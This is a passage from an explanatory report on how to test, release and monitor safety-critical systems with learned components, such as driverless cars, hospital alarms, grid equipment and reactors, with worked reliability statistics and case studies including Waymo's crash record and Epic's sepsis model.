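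Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue to address in the current rule-making. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet. The city has the better argument, because even if each car acts correctly on its own, enough of them can still block an ambulance.

### The minimum

For every hazard that could kill someone, developers should provide at least one safeguard that works when the decision software is completely wrong. This safeguard can be a hard limit, a filter, a fallback controller or a separate protection system, depending on how fast the process changes and what would happen if it stopped.

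Developers should also have to list what the safeguard shares with the software it guards, including sensors, power supply, operating system and training data. Until they have evidence for a lower figure, they should assume that at least a tenth of hazardous errors will affect both the software and the safeguard. They should not count a novelty detector towards a safety target before release, because nobody can know its real error rate by then, but they can still use it to make the system more cautious.

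Each fallback needs its own hazard analysis. For a single unit, the analysis should establish how long the safe state lasts and what has to keep working during that time. It should then cover the case where every unit in the fleet or region enters that state within the same few minutes, with the power and the telephone network out. This is foreseeable, because grid operators and car companies have both experienced it.

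## How much testing is needed before large-scale deployment

Hazard analysis sets a target for a safety function, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, and engineers then have to find out whether the finished system meets it. To do so, they need to compare the amount of testing with the target and check how closely the tests resembled real use. Without these checks, the large totals that developers often cite, such as miles driven or patients scored, mean little.

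### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean result would be. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with one, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

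p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per trial is 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95 percent confidence means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95 percent chance that the system is safe. If a manufacturer submitted 1,000 designs that were all slightly worse than the bound, nearly 50 would pass, and none of them would meet the bound.

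To show with 95 percent confidence that a reactor protection function fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 30,000 demands without a failure, or 46,000 for 99 percent confidence. Real demands are rare, so engineers feed simulated ones into the actual equipment. At ten minutes each, 30,000 demands take about seven months of continuous running, which is practical. Testing to a target ten times stricter would take nearly six years on one test rig.

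It is much harder to show by testing that a car has a low rate of fatal crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation treated each mile as a trial. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

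The test would take far longer if some people died during it. If the cars really killed 20 percent fewer people per mile than human drivers, detecting the difference would take about 5 billion miles of driving, during which about 43 people would die. A company can only collect that many miles by releasing the cars first.

A hospital can measure how often an alarm misses emergencies only by testing it on patients whose condition suddenly worsens. To show that the alarm misses no more than 1 in 100 of these patients, the hospital needs 300 of them, and the alarm must detect them all. If 1 patient in 50 deteriorates, that takes about 15,000 admissions. The other 14,700 patients can be used only to measure how often the alarm goes off unnecessarily.

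The rule assumes that trials are independent, and this assumption is easy to violate. Engineers might make 30,000 tests by replaying 300 recordings with 100 small changes each. If the changes hardly ever affect the outcome, the tests are equivalent to only about 300 independent ones, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They treat the chance of failing immediately after another failure as a separate unknown, so an assessor can state how strongly they doubt independence.

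The trials must also resemble real use. A trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same picture, so, as Pai explains, its failure probability depends on how often it receives each kind of input. Imagine a detector that makes one error in 1,000 pictures in clear weather and one in 20 in fog. Its error rate is about 0.15 percent in a city with fog 1 percent of the time, and about 1.1 percent, about seven times as high, in a city with fog 20 percent of the time. Engineers can't reliably predict the error rate in the second city from a test in the first unless they report the results for fog separately.

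### What testing alone cannot establish

The target for aircraft flight controls is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 machines running continuously. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that nobody can measure such reliability statistically. It also found that models that extrapolate from a falling failure rate still need far too much testing. Running several separately written programs side by side doesn't help enough, because the calculation of their combined reliability assumes that they fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that such programs do not fail independently.

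Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible. After T hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is:

T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for another million is about one in 1,000. An assessor who is confident about a million hours after testing for 1,000 must have been nearly that confident before the test.

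That earlier confidence could come from careful design, mathematical proof or experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that combining such evidence raises the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but not by enough to reach one failure in a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but also states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

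Airliners rarely crash, even though they are full of software that nobody tested for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify software against its specification. The accidents involving software came from wrong or missing requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. So engineers can evidently achieve reliability that they cannot prove by testing.

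Aviation engineers achieved their safety record with code that they could read and understand. Bloomfield and Rushby write that with learned components, engineers currently have to use methods that treat the software as a black box, such as random testing, and that these "deliver very low confidence". The aviation record is therefore a better reason to give a neural network an independent safeguard than to trust the network untested. With the safeguard, the network itself needs to meet only a target that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

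### Adding what engineers already know

Bloomfield and Rushby separate two judgments: how safe a system is, and how sure anyone can be about it. The second can matter more. Suppose experts are 99 percent sure that a protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and have no idea what happens if they are wrong. In the worst case, it then always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as:

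0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

That is about one in 100, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 percent of doubt. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) looked for rigorous ways to use such incomplete beliefs.

Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an assessor to say how plausible every possible failure rate is before the test, and few people can do this honestly. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs. The calculation then uses the complete set of beliefs that is compatible with them and gives the least favourable answer.

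Zhao and colleagues applied it to road deaths. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that a car meets its design goal of at most ε deaths per mile. The assessor wants to end up 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than p. In the worst case, all the belief sits at two points. A share θ is exactly at the goal, and the rest is just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to catch. For a test without deaths, the number of miles is then approximately:

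n = ln(19 · (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human rate and ε at one hundredth of that rate. They calculated the 10 and 90 percent rows below, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
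| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | none |

The method can be dangerous because, as the last row shows, an assessor who starts out 95 percent confident needs no road test at all. The argument then depends entirely on the reasons for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers have verified by conventional means, but a developer's general optimism would not be enough. The method also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that each mile is independent of the others.

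The conservative method becomes much stricter once deaths occur. In the comparison with 43 deaths, it required about 79 billion miles instead of 5 billion.

An old version's record also counts for less in this calculation than one might expect. Suppose a car has covered 69 million miles without a death, and its maker then updates the software. If the assessor is 99 percent sure that the update made the car no less safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. This is because the calculation does not count the new version's own good design, only the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

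Even a conservative calculation can be too optimistic if the records are vague. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Recording the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who knows only that something went wrong can regain 95 percent confidence through further testing. An assessor with the same prior beliefs who knows the type of failure may never regain it, because if a good monitor would almost never fail in that way, the failure is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good.

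Few real assessors would be so sceptical. In practice, testers should record what kind of failure occurred, and assessors should decide beforehand how rare each kind could plausibly be. Setting a minimum rate for each kind makes the amount of further testing needed finite again.

### Making each test count for more

Testers can learn more by staging the situations in which a failure would matter than by driving mile after mile on a quiet motorway. Suppose a car must not fail to make way for an ambulance more than once in a million trips, and it meets an ambulance once in 10,000 trips. The limit is then one failure in 100 encounters. Staging 300 varied encounters without a failure is enough to show that the car meets this limit, whereas ordinary driving would take 3 million trips to produce as many encounters.

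This saving depends on knowing how often the car meets ambulances, and on staging encounters that resemble real ones. The catalogue must also be complete, because the test results won't account for accidents in situations that nobody listed. Testing the 2,400 combinations of light, weather and pedestrians described earlier 300 times each would still take 720,000 tests.

Accelerated testing makes rare events common and then corrects for having done so. For example, if drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 miles but do it every 10 miles in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. In general:

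estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ P(i) / Q(i), summed over the tests that end in a crash

Here, n is the number of tests, P(i) is the probability of the events in test i in ordinary traffic, and Q(i) is their probability in the test traffic.

Choosing which events to make more common is difficult. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to select when a surrounding car should make a dangerous move, using only the moments that affected safety. They tested the method in simulation and with a real automated car on test tracks in Michigan, where the surrounding traffic was virtual. It estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have. If the same speed-up applied to RAND's 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough.

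The method would apply only if its model of ordinary traffic is accurate. If drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the estimate of those crashes will be a third of what it should be. The test traffic must also include every kind of move that could cause a crash, because no correction can recover an event that never occurs in the test. Even then, the method only speeds up the search for crashes caused by other drivers' behaviour. It doesn't test whether a camera recognises a real lorry in fog, or what 800 cars do in a power cut.

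### Simulation and the real world

Simulation costs little enough to allow testing on a huge scale. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Simulated miles cannot replace road miles, because a simulator contains only the rain, reflections and human behaviour that its programmers put there. The National Academies committee lists the difference between simulation and reality as a cause of distribution shift.

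Engineers can measure how a simulator differs from reality by running the same scenarios in simulation and on a test track. Suppose a car passes 300 scenarios in simulation and then all 300 on the track. By the rule of three, up to 1 percent of the simulator's passes could still be wrong. A billion more simulated passes would not reduce this figure, because they would share the simulator's errors. Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at showing that there are none. Engineers can check a simulated crash by running the same scenario on a track the next day.

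Grid engineers can test a real relay or inverter on a simulated grid. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer calculates the grid's voltages and currents thousands of times a second and feeds them to the device. The device responds as it would on a real line, and the computer calculates how its response changes the grid. Engineers can repeat a short circuit like the ones at Odessa thousands of times, varying the voltages, timings and settings, without risking a blackout. This would directly check whether an inverter keeps supplying power.

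Hardware-in-the-loop tests connect a real device to a simulated grid, which may not match the actual one. After the Odessa losses, NERC complained that models from plant owners often failed to reproduce how their equipment had behaved. Laboratories also usually test only one device or a few, so they can miss interactions among many generators like those that made the Iberian blackout grow. Installers may later choose settings that nobody tested. Engineers therefore need to test the settings used in the field and replay recorded disturbances to check that the model behaves like the actual grid.

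### Silent trials and the sepsis model

Hospitals can test prediction software on real patients without exposing them to its mistakes. In a silent trial, the software processes live data and records its predictions, but staff do not see them. Carmakers similarly run new software in "shadow mode", without letting it steer.

Running a monitor silently also makes the results easier to interpret. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, nobody knows whether the braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on the model they use. If the monitor only records its decision, the outcome often shows whether the car needed to brake. This works less well in hospitals, because doctors may treat a patient for their own reasons and prevent the emergency that the software predicted.

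*The Silent Trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound pictures to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The team measured it by its AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The silent trial revealed that the model's AUC had fallen from 0.90 in development to 0.50. The patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

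Many American hospitals had skipped this kind of check with a much more widely used product. Hundreds of hospitals used a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic patient records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, including 2,552 with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*).

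At the alert threshold studied, the model would have flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18 percent. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, about two-thirds of the total. Doctors were already treating most of the sepsis patients it did identify. It found 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays flagged.

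Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. A different threshold could have caught more cases with more false alarms, or fewer cases with fewer false alarms. But it would not have changed the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk and doesn't depend on the threshold.

In 2022, the news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The new version relied less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. That input had been a serious weakness because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. In 2024, another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, examined the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised sepsis, the model did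 about as well as guessing.

A randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that the model's alerts sped up treatment. It covered about 600 emergency patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Patients received antibiotics after about 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts, compared with 3.0 hours when the alerts were hidden. This is consistent with the Michigan results, because even a mediocre model can be useful if pharmacists act quickly on its alerts. Staff can also make a good model useless by ignoring it. A silent trial doesn't show how staff will respond, so a hospital also needs a limited trial with the alerts switched on. The National Academies committee found very little research on testing whole systems like this, rather than the model alone.

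### Shortcuts and separate test data

A learned component can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It scored an AUC of 0.93 on new X-rays from the same systems but 0.82 on X-rays from a third. The network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was much more common in one of the systems.

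More test pictures from the original hospitals would not have exposed this, because they would have contained the same clue. The committee recommends mutation tests, in which engineers change something irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same. They might move a pedestrian from a pavement to a car park, or cover the hospital's label on an X-ray. They can also remove the pedestrian, and if the software still reports one, it is probably relying on the background. Other tools highlight which parts of a picture influenced the answer, but the committee warns that using them takes a lot of labour. Mutation tests and highlighting tools both work best when someone already suspects a particular shortcut.

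Developers can also overfit to the test. Suppose they try 20 versions that are all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Developers who choose the version with the best result may overfit in this way without meaning to cheat.

The committee wants a separate team to do the testing, write its own data requirements and collect its own data, because developers who forgot about wheelchairs when they collected training pictures would probably forget them in the test as well. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently and comparing them, since disagreement is a sign that someone missed something. The testers should tell developers whether a version passed and give them enough detail to correct a dangerous failure, but the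 testers then need new data for the next attempt.

### Results for each situation

A large test can still contain very little evidence about the most dangerous conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a pedestrian detector on a public dataset of street images and calculated its results separately for combinations of weather and light.

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
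|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65 percent |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65 percent |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58 percent |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25 percent |

These rates count every labelled person in a single picture, including small and distant ones, so they don't measure the chance that a car would overlook someone in its path. The overall rate looks very precise because it comes from nearly 25,000 people, but it is a poor estimate of the rate in fog.

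With only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 percent, even if the 22 results were independent. Herd and colleagues use this uncertainty to decide what to do next. The model needs improving if the rate is low and based on plenty of data, while high uncertainty means running more tests or keeping the car out of those conditions. Fog meets both conditions for concern, because the range is wide and even its top is far below 65 percent.

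Their method also adjusts for uncertainty about the conditions. If the software estimates an 80 percent chance of rain when a failure occurs, the method counts 0.8 of that failure towards rain and 0.2 towards dry weather. Wrong labels do more harm. When the researchers deliberately labelled some results from clear days as fog, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved, and the effect was largest where they had little data. Each situation also has to be narrow enough for the failure rate within it to be roughly constant. "Fog" may be too broad, because it could include both a light haze and fog in which a driver can hardly see the bonnet.

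### What "extensive testing" should mean

A developer who promises "extensive testing" should have to publish a plan before the test begins. For a hospital alarm that warns of sudden deterioration, the plan might contain the following (the figures are invented):

1. On this hospital's general wards, the alarm misses at most 20 percent of patients who deteriorate. The hospital wants 95 percent confidence in this claim, and sets a separate limit for false alarms.
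2. The test continues until 300 patients have deteriorated, which should take about 15,000 admissions.
3. The final version of the software runs silently on the live data of every patient admitted, including at night and at weekends. A separate team decides who deteriorated without seeing the alarm's predictions.
4. The team reports misses and false alarms separately for each ward, for day and night, and for patient groups that may differ. A group with fewer than 30 deteriorating patients counts as untested, because even a perfect result would leave a possible miss rate of about 10 percent.
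5. The alarm fails if it misses more than 48 of the 300 patients, or exceeds a limit set in advance for any single group.

The limit of 48 misses in 300 trials is 16 percent rather than 20 because an alarm with a true miss rate of 20 percent could, by luck, miss somewhat fewer during the test. Developers can also allow a few failures when testing for very rare ones, but the test must then be longer. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000 demands, a test needs about 30,000 demands with no failures, 47,000 with one, or 63,000 with two.

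Before testing starts, engineers have to choose how many demands to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan to run 30,000 demands without a failure, see one failure, and decide to allow it and continue to 47,000. A system exactly at the maximum allowed failure rate then has two chances to pass, and its total chance of passing rises from 5 percent to nearly 8. If they change the software after the failure, they have to restart the count at zero because they are testing a new version.

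A strict rule will also reject some good systems. A system twice as reliable as the target still has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 demands, and one ten times as reliable has a 26 percent chance. Developers therefore need to build systems that are much more reliable than the target or pay for longer tests. If even the longest practical test cannot support the reliability claim, they should add a safeguard so that they can claim less for the software, or restrict its use while they gather evidence after release.

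## Staged release, monitoring and control of changes

When a safety claim needs more evidence than testing can supply, the rest has to come from use. The public bears a risk while the developer learns, and most people exposed never agreed to take part. The National Academies committee wants outside reviewers to examine a deployment plan before release, as ethics boards do with medical experiments, and to keep reviewing it afterwards.

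### Stages with rules between them

Developers usually widen a release in four stages. The rules in this table are examples. A developer should set the rules for each stage before it starts, because a company with a launch date can easily find reasons to continue.

| Stage | Driverless car | Hospital alarm | Go on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Software plans, a person drives | Alarm records its predictions, staff don't see them | It meets the targets in the test plan | It makes a dangerous error that no safeguard would catch |
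| Supervised use | A specialist sits behind the wheel | A small team checks every alert | Supervisors rarely have to prevent harm | Nobody can explain why a supervisor had to step in |
| Small scale | A few dozen cars in one district | Two wards | The possible harm in the next stage is acceptable | Injuries reach a preset number, or a new hazard appears |
| Full scale | One city after another | One ward after another | Each expansion has its own evidence | Performance drifts, or more units need help than staff can handle |

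Each time a supervisor steps in, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, as they do when a monitor makes a car brake. Engineers bring a new reactor into use by raising its power in steps and holding it at each level for tests, because they can't start with a small fleet as they can with cars.

Waymo expands its service in stages. In July 2026, it was preparing to drive without a specialist on board in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, with only employees as passengers at first. In Houston and Dallas, it admitted people from a waiting list in February and everyone else in August. When Waymo put its software into a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it went back to having a specialist on board. That was the right decision, because evidence from earlier vehicles applies less well to a new one. Waymo has published its criteria for approving software,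 but its launch announcements don't specify how many incidents would make it stop.

### How much harm the next stage could bring

Suppose a fleet has driven a million miles without a serious injury. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles. If the company then drives ten million more miles, it could cause 30 serious injuries. After n miles without an injury, the expected number in a next stage of m miles could be as high as:

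3 · m / n

The number depends on how long the next stage is compared with all the driving before it. If each stage doubles the company's total mileage, the number stays at 3, and ten stages take the total from a million miles to about a billion. Once someone is injured, the company has to recalculate the number.

A million miles without a serious injury is weak evidence that a car is safe. According to Waymo, human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates. A car with the same rate has an 81 percent chance of completing a million miles without such a crash, and a car with five times that rate still has a 35 percent chance. It takes about 14 million miles without a serious injury to bring the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the car's crash rate down to the human rate.

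The company can use the same figures to choose a stop rule. Suppose the next stage is five million miles, and the company will halt it at the third crash with a serious injury. This rule would wrongly stop a car as safe as a human driver about 9 percent of the time, and would stop a car five times as dangerous about 90 percent of the time. A lower limit would stop more dangerous cars but also more safe ones. The company should investigate the first and second crashes too.

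Waymo (2023), for example, reported no injuries in its fleet's first million driverless miles, and two collisions of the kind that drivers typically report to the police. The upper bound for crashes with any injury was therefore 3 per million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, later put the human rate at 2.80, so the first million miles could not show that the cars were safer than human drivers. After 7.14 million miles, they calculated a rate of 0.41 for Waymo, 85 percent below the human rate. The journal version of their paper gave 80 percent. A rate of 0.41 corresponds to only three crashes, so one extra crash is enough to explain the difference between the two percentages.

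### Many copies of one program

Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, as when one falls asleep. Cars in an automated fleet run copies of the same program, so if one car mishandles a situation, every other car that meets it will probably mishandle it too.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1-in-3,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one car fails per day on average, and six or more fail on the same day only about once in five years. If a single cause produces all the failures, all 3,000 cars fail together about once in eight years on average, with no failures in between. The long-run failure rate per mile is the same in both cases. A company could therefore have an excellent crash record for years and still be exposed to a failure of its whole fleet.

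Fleet mileage can also make the evidence seem more varied than it is. A thousand cars driven through one dry summer cover many miles but provide no evidence of how they handle floods. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

A software update can make many computers fail at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world at the same time. About 8.5 million of them crashed, and some hospitals had to cancel operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike then promised to send such updates to small groups of computers first.

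Staged release works well against frequent faults but can miss rare ones. Suppose a company installs an update on 30 of its 3,000 cars for ten days, or 300 car-days in total. A fault that occurs on average once every 20 car-days will almost certainly appear. A fault that occurs once every 1,000 car-days has only a 26 percent chance of appearing, yet it would occur about three times a day once the whole fleet had the update. The first cars should therefore cover different cities and weather, and the company needs a tested way to restore the old version.

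### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis provide the best public evidence from a staged release. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), makes an independent comparison using the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. It includes only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

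| Comparison | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent (60 to 75) |
| Teoh and colleagues, injury crashes | same | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81 percent (68 to 89) |
| Waymo, any injury | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
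| Waymo, any airbag deployed | same | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | same | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |

The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even at the top of the 95 percent interval for a count of three, Waymo's rate would be about 85 percent below the human rate.

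The latest peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) by Kusano's group at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was 96 percent (interval 87 to 99), for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's own later figures show a reduction of only 48 percent for rear-end injury crashes. These make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes, and other drivers probably cause most of them. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

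### The dispute over the comparison

Waymo supplies the mileage in all these studies and writes the crash reports, which is a fair criticism of them. IIHS removed part of the problem by judging each crash itself, but nobody outside the company has the records needed to check the mileage.

Another objection is that an empty car has no passengers to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. In a single-author preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined the more severe crashes of several companies' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 14 percent of the crashes with an empty car and 44 percent of those with an occupied one, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. Jang concluded that empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the difference in severity. This is a serious problem for the injury figures. Crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82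 percent, and empty cars hardly affect that figure because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The human crash rate is also uncertain. Drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are missing from police records. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes is about 74 percent, and the number of crashes avoided is about 510. Waymo's statement that "at least 841 people" avoided injuries depends on the same correction, which is reasonable but too uncertain to justify the words "at least".

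Once the 32 percent correction is removed, Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers is close to the one IIHS used in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but still about 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. This is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars drive, while IIHS used the whole urban area. IIHS's figures still give a 76 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, but only a 35 percent reduction in all police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting could explain the smaller reduction. The data support this, since more than half of the recorded human-driver crashes in San Francisco involve an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, so many minor crashes are probably missing from San Francisco's records.

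The average driver is also a low standard, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, which used newer cars as the benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those cars, so the age of the cars in the comparison explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's cars very probably crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven enough miles to compare death rates separately. The results also can't be applied to other companies, which publish few or no mileage figures. Crash rates also leave out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as the delay to an ambulance caused by a stopped car during San Francisco's power cut.

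### Watching for drift

A crash total over many years can hide a recent decline in safety because it combines old and new software. The simplest check is to subtract the previous total from the latest one, which leaves only the most recent period. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, with about 156 injury crashes. In the following quarter, it drove another 50.7 million miles and had about 27. At the earlier rate it would have had about 36, so there is no sign of a decline in safety, though the improvement could be due to luck or a different mix of cities. This check is nearly useless for serious injuries because fewer than one would be expected in a quarter.

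Hospitals can detect a gradual decline sooner by keeping a running sum. Suppose an alarm normally misses four deteriorating patients a week, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to six. Every week, staff update the sum:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + misses this week − 5)

They investigate when the sum reaches 5. If misses rise to six a week, the sum takes about five weeks on average to get there. If nothing has changed, a false alarm occurs about once every 41 weeks.

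Checking a hospital alarm's predictions against outcomes works only if staff find out which patients it missed, which can take days. A car can check some predictions much sooner because, as the National Academies committee notes, a pedestrian's actual path is known within seconds. Engineers can also monitor inputs, such as patients' ages or the share of foggy pictures. These are available at once, but they can change without doing any harm, and a component can get worse while they look normal. Both kinds of monitoring need separate results for small groups, because an average can hide a decline in one of them.

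### Near misses and incident reports

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the water level cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues about the incident, but the warning did not reach other plants. Eighteen months later, nearly the same sequence caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

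Near misses are much more common than accidents, so they can reveal a hazard earlier. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends counting near misses and anomalies as performance indicators. Designers can set a margin around each known hazard and record every time the system enters it. But the system does not record some near misses. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a car, and the car measures the required two-metre gap and registers no problem. To find such cases, engineers have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking.

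American regulators and industry bodies also collect reports from outside the company:

| Setting | What companies report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Crashes with the automation on shortly before impact | Mileage, and dangerous acts without a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus |
| Medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them | The number of devices in use, and harm that nobody connects with the device |
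| Grids | Large losses of power or generation | Small disconnections that could reveal the same wrong settings |
| Nuclear plants | Reactor trips, and conditions that could have disabled a safety function | Minor faults, which stay in the plant's own records |

The nuclear system is the most useful of these for prevention, because operators have to report a disabled safeguard even if nobody needed it.

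The car database needs a lot of cleaning before use. Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and read the descriptions by hand, which they call unsustainable as fleets grow. Operators write these descriptions and can redact parts of them. Jang found that 18 percent of the descriptions of crashes with a deployed airbag did not mention the airbag. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

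### Two faults in diabetes equipment

In February 2024, Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its insulin pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra communication with the phone after each restart drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down sooner than its wearer expected and stop delivering insulin. By mid-April, Tandem had received 224 reports of injuries and none of deaths. It replaced the app with a corrected version. The dosing algorithm had worked correctly, so testing the algorithm alone would not have found the fault.

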